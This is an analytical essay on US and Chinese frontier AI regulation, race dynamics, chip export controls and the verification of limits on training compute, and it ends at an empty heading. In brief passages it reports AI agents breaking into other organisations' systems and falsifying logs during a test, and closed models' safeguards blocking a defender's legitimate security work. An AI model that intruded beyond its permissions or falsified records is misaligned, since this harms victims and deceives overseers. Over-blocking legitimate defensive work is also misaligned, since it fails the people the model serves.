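A Chinese technical standard from 2024 requires a company to have at least 500 test questions that its model should refuse, and the model must refuse at least 95% of them. The company needs another 500 that the model should answer, and the model may refuse no more than 5% of these, so a company cannot pass by making the model refuse everything. An earlier draft, covered in the South China Morning Post's *China proposes tougher curbs on generative AI training data and models*, would have excluded any source of training data with more than 5% illegal content. Illegal content includes pornography and incitement to violence, and Beijing also censors political topics such as Taiwan's status.

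Rules in force since September 2025 also require companies to label AI-generated material, both visibly and in the file's hidden data. Rules for services that imitate people took effect on 15 July 2026. That month, the same newspaper reported that ByteDance and Alibaba would disable custom humanlike agents as the rules approached. Chinese regulation can therefore take a product off the market, which California's frontier law cannot do.

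China's binding rules also do not yet cover frontier risk. They mainly control the content that models produce for the public. A model could meet every censorship requirement on Taiwan and still be able to plan a cyberattack. A company does not need to register a model that it keeps for its own use, however much computing power was used to build it. The amended Cybersecurity Law, in force since January 2026, calls for stronger monitoring of AI risks but sets no test or threshold for dangerous capabilities.

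China addresses frontier risk more directly in voluntary documents. Besides the framework from Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI, a government-backed standards committee published the second version of its *AI Safety Governance Framework* in September 2025. It discusses loss of control and the use of AI to help build weapons of mass destruction, but companies face no penalty for ignoring it. Chinese companies may take official guidance more seriously than American ones would, since the same government approves their products. Outsiders have no good way to measure how much difference this makes.

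### Beijing's draft export controls

On 16 October 2026, China's commerce and science ministries proposed adding 40 technologies, 23 of which concern AI, to the list of technologies whose export is banned or requires a licence. The Commerce Ministry's reasons resemble frontier safety concerns. In Global Times' *China’s proposed AI tech export controls aim to ensure safety*, the ministry's spokesperson warns that non-state groups could acquire AI that writes and modifies malicious code by itself, and that such tools could be used against critical infrastructure.

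The controls apply to transfers abroad, so a Chinese company could still build the restricted technology and use it at home. According to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026), an analysis of the draft, a company would need a licence to export the core technology of a model that reaches 10^26 FLOP or two trillion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), or that ranks in the global top ten on some measure. KSAT reports outright bans on exporting core technology from models trained on sensitive national data, and on exporting agents designed for uses such as national defence systems.

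The draft would leave foreigners much of their access to Chinese AI. Shivam (2026), in *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem*, reports that the controls would not cover use through websites, apps and programming interfaces. Technology already in the public domain would also be exempt, and the ministry promises automatic licences for open-source work. These terms suit a government that wants to sell AI services abroad without losing control of the technology behind them. The controls would do much less to keep dangerous capabilities from criminals, who can misuse a model through an app.

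Since 16 October, Chinese companies have had to register before they transfer the listed technologies abroad, including through a sale of the company to a foreign owner. The licences and bans are not in force. The public could comment until 15 November, and no final version appears to have come out by 4 December. In an article published after Washington's November chip restrictions, Gulf News still described the controls as proposed.

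Laws can use the same figure, 10^26, without setting the same limits. ChinaTalk traces the figure to a 2023 Biden executive order. California adopted it to decide who must publish safety documents, and China proposes to use it to decide who needs an export licence. The United States also used it in an export rule on model weights, which it issued in January 2025 and withdrew that May.

The threshold also excludes Chinese models for now. ChinaTalk, citing Epoch AI, reports that no released Chinese model was estimated to have reached 10^26 FLOP by 20 October, and that the largest had used about 2 × 10^25. That is above the EU threshold but far below those of California, New York and Illinois. California's frontier law would therefore not apply to such a model, even if it were popular in San Francisco and very good at hacking.

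### A model with 3 × 10^26 FLOP

Suppose a company with $600 million in annual revenue trains a model with 3 × 10^26 FLOP and releases it to the public everywhere in February 2027. The model is at 30 times the EU threshold and three times the American and Korean ones. The company would have these duties:

- In the EU, it notifies the Commission within two weeks of knowing that the model will pass 10^25 FLOP, which could be before training starts. It tests the model, reduces the risks, secures the model and reports serious incidents. Its largest possible fine is $18 million (3% of revenue), or €15 million if that is more.
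- Under US federal law, it has no duty specific to frontier AI. If it joined the White House accord, it would be promising internal controls and an outside audit.
- In California, it publishes its framework, and by release day a report on the model with its risk assessments. It sends the state its summaries on internal use, protects whistleblowers, and reports critical incidents within 15 days.
- In New York, it does much the same, files a disclosure statement, pays its share of the regulator's costs and reports within 72 hours.
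- In Illinois, it files a similar statement, publishes the report on the model and reports within 72 hours. The state's own framework and audit duties start in 2028.
- In South Korea, if the model meets the other two tests, it assesses and reduces risks and sends the results to the ministry.
- In China, it passes the security assessment, registers the service and labels what the model produces. The amount of training compute makes no difference. If the company were Chinese and wanted to license the model's core technology abroad, it would have to register the transfer, and would need a licence if the draft became law unchanged.

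Of these places, only China requires the company to get official approval before releasing the model. None of them requires approval to train it, although New York and Illinois require the company to file a statement first.

Small changes in the example would change which rules apply. If the company had revenue of $400 million, it would be exempt from most duties in the three states. It would still have to publish a basic report and report critical incidents, but the penalty clauses in California and New York cover only large developers. If the company instead used 3 × 10^25 FLOP to train its model, the state and Korean frontier rules would not apply, but the EU's still would.

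The fines would not change the plans of a company that badly wanted to release the model. The company earns about $1.6 million a day, so a $1 million penalty equals about 15 hours of revenue. A state could find several violations, and a company that makes false statements about safety also risks its reputation and perhaps lawsuits. But only the EU's fine grows with the company's size.

### Which incidents start the clock

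California, New York and Illinois define a "critical safety incident" in the same words. The definition covers harm from a catastrophic risk, which generally means more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or over $1 billion in damage. It covers theft of a model or loss of control over it only if someone dies or is hurt. It also covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk, unless the developer was testing for that behaviour.

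OpenAI might not have been required to report its agents' July attack on Hugging Face to California. Nobody was hurt, and the damage was far below $1 billion. But the agents falsified logs during a test of hacking, not deception, so a prosecutor could argue that the deception clause applied. OpenAI could answer that the attack did not raise catastrophic risk enough for the clause to apply. If the clause did apply, the company had until 4 August to tell California, 15 days after it traced the attack to its own agents. New York's rule would have given it until 23 July. Under the EU's code, the attack would probably have counted as a serious cybersecurity breach, with a deadline of 25 July.

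The Australian health portal breach fits the state definition even less well, since the agent only opened files. So the short deadlines in the new laws probably would not have led to an earlier warning in that case. Like a short list of incidents for the US-China channel, the definition leaves out near misses.

Reports under the California law are confidential, and the state publishes only an annual summary without names, starting in 2027. Officials may pass reports to the federal government but don't have to, so state law doesn't guarantee that every serious case will reach Washington for use in the US-China incident channel.

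### Shared paperwork and missing prohibitions

The American and European rules have converged most on documentation. Developers must describe the risks of their systems, test for them, record what they did and report serious incidents to an authority. South Korea requires broadly similar work. A developer can use one set of tests for several governments, and a risk assessment published in California can also be read in Beijing.

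This is partly because lawmakers copied each other and the companies. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) describes how New York amended its law to align with California's, and Illinois drew on both. According to the California law, the major developers had already adopted safety frameworks voluntarily. Making this common practice compulsory holds laggards to it and stops the leaders from quietly giving it up, but it requires the leaders to do little that they weren't already doing.

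Legislatures in New York and California passed limits on AI models that did not become law. New York's RAISE Act, as passed by the legislature in June 2025, would have barred large developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with fines of up to $10 million, or $30 million for repeat offences. Governor Kathy Hochul objected that the bill lacked specificity, and the final version has no such ban and fines a tenth as large. In California, Newsom vetoed a 2024 bill that would have required developers to be able to shut their models down. Fisher Phillips' *California Lawmakers Pass Landmark AI Transparency Law for Frontier Models* notes that the bill's successor has no such requirement.

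There is a reasonable case for starting with disclosure, because nobody knows exactly which test result should keep a model off the market. A rule with the wrong threshold could block useful products and miss dangerous ones. Reports and audits give officials evidence for setting a better threshold later. But this only helps if officials use the evidence before a disaster, and the American states have not given themselves the power to stop a model if the evidence is alarming.

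Chinese authorities review public AI services before release, largely to protect political control and social stability, while the EU and the American states mostly let companies release first and answer for the risks afterwards. China has stronger control over releases, but its tests aren't aimed at frontier risks. It could add tests for biological or cyber capabilities to its existing registration process. The United States would need a new law to do the same, and the federal government has shown no interest in passing one.

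US and Chinese negotiators could probably agree on a common form for safety reports, because companies in both countries already write similar documents. If the negotiators wanted to forbid training certain models, they would have no rule to copy from either country's law.

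## Why the two governments stop short of limits

Washington and Beijing could write a rule of their own, but neither has proposed one. The usual explanation is that the two countries are in a race and whichever slows down first will lose. Aalok Mehta, who runs an AI centre at the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) in Washington, calls this the logic of a "winner-takes-all race" in *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk*. He said in May that almost no American policymakers supported formal talks with China on AI governance. Talks have since begun, but the logic persists. It rules out an agreement only under certain assumptions, which two small games make easier to see.

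### Two versions of the race

In each game, the United States and China choose either to restrain the development of their most capable models or to race, and neither knows the other's choice. The numbers are invented and represent only how much each side values an outcome. The American payoff comes first.

| First game | China restrains | China races |
|---|---|---|
| US restrains | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
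| US races | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

A side that races alone scores 5 because it gains a commanding lead, and the other side scores 0. If both race, each scores 1, since neither pulls ahead and both run the risks. If both hold back, each scores 3. Each side does better by racing whatever the other does, because it scores 5 instead of 3 if the other holds back and 1 instead of 0 if the other races. So both race and score 1 when they could have scored 3. This is the prisoner's dilemma that the Dutch defence minister described in A Coruña.

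Restraint has a better chance if the game repeats, because each side can answer cheating by racing from then on. Suppose each round counts for 0.9 times as much as the one before. Mutual restraint for ever is then worth 3 + 2.7 + 2.43 and so on, which adds up to 30. If one side cheats and the other takes k rounds to notice, the cheat collects 5 a round until then and 1 a round afterwards. Its total comes to 10 × (5 − 4 × 0.9^k). Cheating doesn't pay as long as that total is no more than 30, which works out as:

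0.9^k ≥ (5 − 3) / (5 − 1) = 0.5

Restraint holds for k up to 6, since 0.9^6 is 0.53 and 0.9^7 is 0.48. A side that cheats unnoticed for six rounds gets 28.7, and one that does so for seven gets 30.9. If a round is a month, each side has half a year to catch the other. Detecting cheating sooner therefore makes an agreement easier to keep.

The result depends heavily on the value of 5 assigned to racing alone. If that value were 9, restraint would hold only if cheating went undetected for at most two rounds. Above 21, cheating would be worthwhile even if the other side noticed after a single round. People who believe that the first country to build superintelligence wins everything are in effect assuming a value that high, so in their view no inspection system could catch cheating fast enough to deter it.

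| Second game | China restrains | China races |
|---|---|---|
| US restrains | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| US races | 3, 0 | 2, 2 |

In the second game a lead still has value, but a side that races alone gets only 3, because it is exposed to the dangers of its own models. Each side gets 4 if both show restraint and 2 if both race, while a side that shows restraint alone gets 0. Neither side wants to race against a restrained opponent, so the only reason to race is fear that the other side will. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after Rousseau's hunters, who can catch a deer only if none of them leaves to chase a hare.

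A government that thinks the other side will show restraint with probability p can expect a payoff of 4p from restraint and 3p + 2(1 − p), or 2 + p, from racing. Restraint is at least as good when 4p ≥ 2 + p, that is, when p is at least two-thirds, so a sensible government races if p is 60% and holds back if it is 70%.

Talks therefore matter much more in the second game, where a believable message that raises p from 60% to 70% changes the decision. In a single round of the first game, a government that believed the same message would still race, and would have even more reason to.

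### What each government says about slowing down

Trump's remarks mostly fit the first game. On 13 September, the day after Dario Amodei published his essay calling for slower development, Trump replied that the United States was ahead of China and that "whoever wins AI, wins", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Beijing hits back at calls to curb China's AI development* (2026), an Associated Press story. The Straits Times reports that he was reluctant to add guardrails that month because he wanted to preserve American leadership.

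He has another reason that does not depend on China. *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) quotes his post from 24 September: "Our guardrail is the DOJ!" He apparently thinks prosecutors at the Department of Justice (DOJ) can deal with harmful AI under existing law. They can, but only after the harm has occurred and if the people responsible are within their reach.

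China's Foreign Ministry has been less direct. When a reporter asked about Amodei's essay on 14 September, spokesperson Guo Jiakun said that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would disrupt global AI governance and serve no one's interest. NDTV Profit's *China Differs On Anthropic CEO's AI Slowdown Call* treats this as a rejection of slower development, but the remarks it quotes do not mention pace. Guo was responding to an essay that also called for continued limits on chip sales to China and warned that a Chinese lead would be a grave danger. Global Times called the essay a "Cold War playbook". China has therefore objected on the record to a slowdown that would keep it in second place, but has not said whether it would accept one on equal terms.

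Beijing has also hinted at its conditions for talks. On 30 August a social media account affiliated with the state broadcaster said the United States must first prove that its AI companies face the same safety, disclosure and audit rules. The account often signals official thinking, according to Bloomberg's *China Rebukes Anthropic, Sets Terms for Key US-China AI Dialogue* (2026). It also called for the two sides to jointly distinguish real security threats from ordinary competition. The United States had not publicly offered any such proof when Bessent and He met three weeks later, so Beijing either dropped the demand or did not count the meeting as a substantive discussion.

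Guo's language fits the second game, in which competition leaves everyone worse off. But a government playing the first game would have good reason to talk the same way, since it gains most when only its rival holds back. To show that it believes it is in the second game, China would have to give up something valuable, such as by holding back a model. Neither China nor the United States has done so.

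Some of what Trump says fits neither game. He told APEC leaders that AI was "almost completely good". If he means it, he may prefer that both countries race rather than both hold back. In that case there is no dilemma to solve, and no promise from Beijing could change his mind, because Chinese cheating is not his main worry.

The games leave out a good deal:

- Companies make most of the decisions about pace. Sam Altman told the UN Security Council that OpenAI had slowed its own development before and would again, which no government had required.
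- A government can do more than restrain or race. It could forbid work on biological weapons and race on everything else, and Amodei suggested to the Council that countries start with a ban of that kind.
- Each side detects cheating correctly, if late. In practice a false alarm could end an agreement that both sides were keeping.
- The two players start level. In fact the United States is ahead, and a freeze could leave China behind for good. If China therefore values mutual restraint at only 1, the same as mutual racing, it has no reason to agree however patient it is.

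Jake Sullivan, who dealt with Beijing on AI under Biden, encountered this last problem. He said in May that Chinese officials "naturally view" any American proposal to limit a capability "as being a trap".

### Chip controls and the November rule

The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. Trump tightened the controls early in his second term, then in December 2025 approved sales of Nvidia's H200, a capable but no longer leading chip. Reuters' *Chip export controls not major topic in China talks* reports that by May Washington had cleared about ten Chinese companies to buy the H200 and that none had received a delivery.

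Beijing was part of the reason. The Korea Times' *Why US chip controls took a back seat at Xi-Trump summit* (2026) reports that it has since let a small number of companies buy H200s but capped the quantities. It also cites an estimate by the research firm TrendForce that Chinese suppliers will take nearly 80% of the country's AI server market this year. In November Bessent said the H200 was still the best chip China could buy under licence and noted a "paucity of orders", according to Reuters, carried by AsiaOne. Chinese AI companies would probably buy more if Beijing let them. Reuters found in May that shortages of computing power had forced many Chinese developers to ration access to their models.

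A Chinese company could get around the controls by paying a data centre in Malaysia to run its training on Nvidia chips that it could not legally import. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) explains that American guidance had allowed this because the data centre ships nothing to the customer. The Commerce Department closed the gap with a rule released on 16 November that took effect on the 19th, the day Trump met Xi in Shenzhen.

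Under the rule, a supplier needs a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre anywhere if the supplier knows the centre will give a company based in China more than 12 million units of "total processing performance". This measure combines the number of calculations a chip can do per second with their precision. The limit also covers linked data centres that share work, and access through a middleman. It applies to chips already installed abroad if their owner starts renting them to such a company, according to The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). Data centres that already rent chips to such companies have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence. Companies from Russia, Iran and other countries under American arms embargoes face the same limit.

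Twelve million units equal about 750 of Nvidia's H100 or H200 chips, according to a TechCrunch figure in The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). At 40% of their top speed, a reasonable assumption for training, 750 H100s would perform about 10^25 FLOP in a year. A company would need two years on them to match the training compute of the largest Chinese model known in October, and more than ten to reach 10^26 FLOP. So a company under the limit could still run a business on rented American chips but could hardly train a frontier model on them.

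The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where officials see a higher risk that buyers will pass them on. American companies operating there are exempt if their suppliers file monthly reports. The control on rented computing exempts recommendation systems for shops and social media, which the government does not consider a security threat.

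*Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), a rule from the Bureau of Industry and Security, says its restrictions will "undermine the ability" of such companies to train advanced models on American chips. Officials worry that these models could help with weapons of mass destruction, spying and cyberattacks, and many of the same dangers come up in arguments for an international limit. Washington has chosen to restrict its rival's training compute while leaving its own developers free, which fits the first game, where the best outcome is to race alone.

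China's Foreign Ministry called the rule "economic coercion", according to Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026). Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026) reports that the Commerce Ministry threatened countermeasures if Washington persisted. In September, Paul Triolo had told the South China Morning Post, in an article The Korea Times republished, that Chinese officials would treat any new control as a breach of the Busan truce and retaliate by restricting rare earths, the metals used in magnets and electronics. So far they have held back, and they have extended their pause on other mineral curbs. But the truce ends in weeks, and a Senate defence bill includes a measure to make Japan and the Netherlands match American limits on chipmaking equipment.

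On 4 December Guo warned against a "technological iron curtain", according to Gulf News' *Beijing hits back at Washington's chip export restrictions*. The article says the latest curbs have reportedly slowed some Chinese models, and that Alibaba is training its next flagship model on its own chips. It also says Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told Congress the day before that he believed people were smuggling computers with Nvidia chips into China. The controls therefore slow Chinese developers without stopping them, and give Beijing more reason to build a chip supply that Washington cannot cut off.

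### Accusations of copying

American officials also accuse Chinese companies of copying American models through distillation, in which a developer sends a strong model a huge number of questions and trains its own model to imitate the answers. The developer does not need to steal the original model. The copy can come close to the original on the kinds of tasks the questions covered, but it may not learn to refuse dangerous requests as the original does.

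In April the White House science office wrote of "industrial-scale campaigns" by Chinese actors to copy AI models through distillation, though it did not accuse Beijing of approving them. It said the actors deliberately removed safety protections when copying the models. In September the FBI, the National Security Agency and the government's cybersecurity agency called the efforts "aggressive, malicious". China's Commerce Ministry said the claims were groundless, that many AI companies use distillation and that the United States wanted a monopoly. Distillation is common, and developers often use it to make small versions of their own models, but that does not answer the American complaint, which is about copying a competitor's model without permission.

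These accusations make an agreement harder because they lead Americans to think China is less likely to show restraint. If a developer that copies a model can also remove its safeguards, rules for American developers provide less protection than they seem to.

But easy copying also weakens the case for racing. If rivals can reproduce a leader's model within months and at a fraction of the cost, racing alone doesn't produce a lasting lead, and the 5 in the first game is too high. If it were 4, restraint would survive ten rounds of undetected cheating instead of six. Washington has instead concluded that it should protect its lead more closely.

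### Chips in exchange for safety

Each side has something the other wants, so they could trade. The United States could license a set amount of computing power to Chinese companies, and in return China could accept tests before release or a cap on its largest training runs. If China broke the deal, the United States would stop the licences. Renting out computing power would suit this better than selling chips, because a data centre can cut off a customer but nobody can recall chips already sold to China. The November rule already provides for case-by-case decisions on such licences, although there is no sign that it was designed for a trade.

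Former Biden officials say that at the 2024 talks in Geneva, the Chinese delegation tied progress on AI safety to the removal of chip controls. Roytburg reports that looser controls were again among Xi's top requests in September 2026. Pakistan, a founding member of the AI organisation that China launched in July, told the Security Council that safety measures "must not become instruments of denial of technology".

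Officials nevertheless deny any link. US Trade Representative Jamieson Greer said that export controls did not come up in the New York talks on AI and that national security controls were "off the table" in trade talks that week. He had said much the same after the Beijing summit in May. China did not mention chips in its list of results from Washington or in its account of Shenzhen, three days after the new rule came out. Greer's statements cover particular meetings, so Xi may have raised the subject elsewhere.

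Triolo argues that neither government will acknowledge progress on chips because people at home would see it as a concession. The American government justifies its chip controls as protection against weapons and spying, so announcing that it had traded some of that protection for a promise would be awkward. Members of Congress already want the power to review chip licences. Beijing tells its companies to rely on Chinese chips, so publicly asking for American ones would suggest that the policy had failed.

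Chip restrictions and diplomacy affect each other in practice. Trump suggested on 16 November that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick may have delayed restrictions on one suspected smuggler to avoid a "blow up" with China, according to ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (2026). The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) states that the new rule was "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council. The Treasury, which runs the AI dialogue with China, therefore also controls the most obvious thing the US could trade in those talks.

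A serious flaw in such a trade is that the United States would be giving China computing power it could use to break a limit on training. The H200 may also no longer be worth much to Beijing, which is limiting purchases of it. Better chips or chipmaking machines would be worth more, but those are what Washington is least willing to let China have. Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society asked in September what cooperation on safety could look like while the United States restricts China's computing power, and neither government has answered that publicly.

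### Is China racing for superintelligence?

Many specialists doubt a premise of the race argument, that China is running the same race as the United States. Scott Kennedy of CSIS said in May that the Chinese see "multiple races" and concentrate on spreading AI through manufacturing, robots and the rest of the economy, while American companies aim for artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do any intellectual task a person can. Sullivan said Chinese officials were "not as AGI-pilled" as Americans. Four people who attended the Geneva talks recalled that the Chinese side treated American fears of runaway AI as academic.

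Official plans support this view. The "AI Plus" policy that China's cabinet published in August 2025 set targets for the use of AI, such as having AI agents and devices reach more than 70% of their potential users by 2027. Company valuations also support it. In May, Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, another American think tank, compared OpenAI's valuation of nearly $800 billion with about $20 billion for leading listed Chinese AI companies.

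Daniel Remler, who led AI policy at the State Department under Biden and took part in the Geneva talks, thinks China is behind because it lacks computing power, not because it chose a different goal. He points out that leaders of its top laboratories openly say they are short of chips. The Mythos model also impressed many Chinese technologists "to the point of despair", which suggests that they care about keeping up with the frontier. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, has said that his goal is AGI, and in September 2025 Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, described superintelligence as the ultimate goal.

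Both views can be right if Kennedy is describing the state and Remler the companies. The best evidence about the state is that it capped purchases of H200 chips to protect its own chip industry. A government that wanted superintelligence as soon as possible would let its laboratories buy every chip on offer. Beijing seems willing to lose time at the frontier to gain independence. It may also expect a long race, for which it would need its own chips. Sheehan mentions American suspicions of a secret AGI programme "hidden in the mountains somewhere", but he and most of the others quoted take Beijing's public guidance at face value. On present evidence, China is mainly pursuing wide use of AI, though a few companies would go further if they had the computing power.

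The two views lead to opposite advice. If the Chinese state doesn't want superintelligence, it would give up little by accepting a cap on the largest training runs, and Washington could probably get its agreement with few concessions. No released Chinese model was known to have reached 10^26 FLOP by October, so a cap at that level would for now restrict only American companies. That would make it attractive to Beijing but very hard to get accepted in Washington. If Remler is right, selling China more chips would lead it to race for superintelligence instead of following. Focusing on wide use also carries risks, because an agent that runs a port or a bank can do damage even if it is far from superintelligent.

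### What a lead can protect against

Bessent calls the American lead the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models that attackers already use. The country with the strongest models can find flaws in its own software first and fix them. Amodei also fears that China would misuse a lead, which is another reason for the US to keep its own. Americans who have never thought about losing control of AI can share that fear.

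A lead could also give developers time to work on safety. If the United States is a year and a half ahead, as Trump has claimed, its developers could stop for a year to do that work and still be in front. If the lead is seven months, Epoch AI's estimated average for 2023 to 2025, the stop would have to be much shorter. Amodei wants both the chip controls and a slower pace, which makes sense if the controls make it possible to slow down. But a government that treats the lead itself as the goal won't want to give up any of it for a pause.

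The American lead in AI did not prevent the accidents of summer 2026, in which agents from American companies broke into other organisations' systems. The leading country reaches dangerous capabilities first, so it is likely to have the first accidents with them. After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, told the Security Council that his team had tried to defend itself with closed American models, but their safeguards blocked the work, so it used an open Chinese model instead. This was one case, and developers can change their safeguards, but it shows that people under attack don't always benefit from a lead in capability.

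Shared accidents can turn the first game into the second. Suppose that if either side races, both can expect to lose c from accidents that cross borders. Mutual restraint still yields 3, while racing alone now yields 5 − c, which is less than 3 when c is above 2. Restraint is then worthwhile if the probability that the other side will restrain itself is at least 1/(c − 1). When c is 2.5, that minimum is again two-thirds.

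But 2.5 is a large loss on a scale where mutual restraint is worth 3. The summer's break-ins did little lasting damage and would not by themselves justify such a figure. The case for it rests on accidents that haven't happened, such as an agent that shuts down a power grid or one that nobody can stop. Experts disagree widely about how likely those are. A government that puts c at 0.5 is still in the first game, and its best choice in a single round is to race.

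Both governments would also have to believe the larger figure. If only Beijing did, Washington would race, and Beijing would expect this and race too. Chow (2026), in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*, reports former American officials' argument that safety talks give Washington valuable insight into China's advances and weaknesses. Beijing can learn about American weaknesses from them too. Each government might also raise its estimate of c if it heard in detail what the other's agents had done.

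## How a limit could be checked across borders

Even if both governments came to prefer mutual restraint, each would want proof that the other was complying. The checks would have to work against a state trying to cheat with the help of its intelligence services.

Under a modest limit, for example, neither country would allow a training run above 10^26 FLOP without first notifying the other. A company that gave notice would have complied, so inspectors would mainly look for undeclared runs.

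### How large the run would be

Nvidia's H100 chip can perform at most 989 trillion operations a second in the 16-bit arithmetic common in training. Chips spend part of their time waiting for data, so suppose each one manages 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second. The run then needs:

10^26 / (4 × 10^14) = 2.5 × 10^11 chip-seconds

Ninety days is about 7.8 million seconds, so finishing in that time takes about 32,000 chips. At roughly 1.4 kilowatts per chip, including cooling and networking, they draw about 45 megawatts, roughly as much as 37,000 American homes.

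A party that cheats could use fewer chips for longer. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, estimate how easily others could find sites of different sizes. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American group that wants to halt the development of superintelligence.

| H100-class chips | Power | Time to reach 10^26 FLOP | Could others find the site? |
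|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 140 MW | 29 days | Easily |
| 32,000 | 45 MW | 90 days | Probably |
| 10,000 | 14 MW | 9.5 months | Probably |
| 1,000 | 1.4 MW | 8 years | Unclear |
| 100 | 140 kW | 79 years | With difficulty |

A single site small enough to hide would therefore take years to finish the training run, and by then the model would be out of date. This is the best reason to think such a limit can be checked. But the detection estimates are only informed guesses by people who want a treaty.

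The chip count also depends on how the limit defines an operation. H100s work twice as fast in 8-bit arithmetic as in 16-bit, and at half their top 8-bit speed, about 13,000 of them could finish in 90 days.

### Declaring and counting chips

Checking would start with a list of chip clusters. The MIRI draft gives each country 120 days to register every cluster of more than 16 H100s or their equivalent, including the chips' location and serial numbers. The country updates the register every 90 days and gives 14 days' notice before it moves any chips. The draft covers such small clusters because it bans training above 10^24 FLOP, which 16 H100s could reach in about two years. If the limit were 10^26 FLOP, registration could start at sites of about 1,000 chips, and far fewer businesses would have to let inspectors in.

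Inspectors can check a long list of chips by sampling. Suppose a country registers a million chips, then secretly moves 32,000 of them, or 3.2%, to a hidden site. If inspectors ask to see 93 registered chips picked at random, the chance that all 93 are in place is 0.968^93, or about 5%, so they would catch the cheating about 95% of the time. This would not work if the country had never listed the 32,000 chips.

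Inspectors would have to track production to find unlisted chips. Scher and colleagues consider this feasible because so few companies are involved. Nvidia designs most AI chips, TSMC in Taiwan makes around 90% of the most advanced processors, and the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of a machine needed to produce them. China's own chip industry is the main difficulty, since foreign companies' records don't cover what it makes. American export controls make a future limit harder to check because they push China to expand that industry.

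Taiwan would also need a role, although Beijing would not accept it as a party to a treaty. Taiwan already lets the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspect its nuclear facilities without belonging to the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Scher and colleagues suggest a similar arrangement for chips.

*Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) rates on-site inspection as established but invasive. A newer, non-invasive method is to time a chip's replies to servers at known locations. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a chip that replies within five milliseconds must be within 500 kilometres of the server. This shows roughly where the chip is but not what it is computing. The paper suggests using export enforcement to test methods that later AI agreements could rely on.

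### What satellites and power records show

A satellite can photograph a 45-megawatt data centre with its cooling equipment and substation, and an infrared camera can detect the waste heat. But nobody can tell from the pictures whether the building holds AI chips or ordinary servers, or whether the chips are training a model or answering customers' questions. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) treats satellite images as supplementary evidence, because a government can build underground, under water or inside a building that looks like another kind of facility. A large aluminium smelter uses hundreds of megawatts, so an extra 45 for a data centre hidden there might not stand out.

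Electricity records could reveal a large new customer, but the grid in China belongs mostly to the state, which could alter them.

Power measurements are more useful inside a declared site, where inspectors can install their own meters and compare the electricity used with the work declared. But this comparison may not be precise enough to reveal a secret run. A site with 100,000 chips can perform about 1.26 × 10^27 useful operations in a year, enough for more than 12 runs at the limit. One secret run would be about 8% of that total, so inspectors would miss it if their estimates were off by more than that. At a site with a million chips, it would be about 0.8%.

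### Confirming what the chips computed

Baker and colleagues, most of whom work at the American research organisation RAND, propose six layers of checks. Three are technical: security features inside the chips, devices that intercept data moving between chips, and sensors such as power meters. The other three are whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and spying. Each layer, if fully built, should be enough to check an agreement by itself, so a country that wanted to cheat would have to defeat all six.

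Inspectors can confirm a declared training run by repeating parts of it. The developer saves copies of the model during training, along with the data used between one copy and the next. Inspectors pick a few of these intervals at random, run them again on chips they trust and check whether each result roughly matches the next saved copy. A developer may be able to forge records that pass this test, and researchers are still working on ways to catch that.

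A developer could also disguise a secret run as work for customers. Devices that intercept data between chips could expose this, but the strongest versions would require manufacturers to redesign hardware next to the chips. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) instead proposes recording the traffic between a data centre and the outside world, using a method that doesn't require the two sides to trust the same processor. This gives inspectors raw evidence of what a known site did, but it can't help them find a secret one.

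Chips that kept a signed log of their own work would provide the most exact evidence. Baker and colleagues doubt that today's chips are secure enough, because individual researchers on small budgets have repeatedly broken the security features of leading companies' hardware. They calculate that replacing four million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

The checks that rely on staff need no new technology. OpenAI's paper on GPT-4 lists 287 contributors and Google's paper on Gemini lists 1,254, so a secret project of that size could easily leak. A government could limit this risk by using a small, closely watched team, and AI that writes more of the code will make small teams more capable. Anyone who told a rival government about a secret state project would risk prison, so the two countries would have to protect people who report to inspectors.

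### Inspections on suspicion

If a tip or a satellite image pointed to an undeclared site, inspectors would need the right to enter it. The MIRI draft borrows the challenge inspection from the Chemical Weapons Convention, which lets a member demand a search of any site in another member's territory. Under the convention, the search goes ahead unless three quarters of the executive council vote against it within 12 hours. Under the MIRI draft, these searches need the approval of a council whose first members are the United States and China, and which as a general rule acts only by consensus. Unless a final treaty exempted inspections from that rule, either country could veto a search of its own territory.

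Even a strong right to inspect may go unused. No member is known to have demanded a challenge inspection under the convention, partly because a government that accuses another would look foolish if inspectors found nothing.

Inspectors who arrived late would still find the chips, because 32,000 chips, at eight to a server, fill 4,000 servers, which nobody could remove overnight. The operator could delete the model much faster, so inspectors might prove that the data centre was illegal without learning what it had trained.

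### Ways around the threshold

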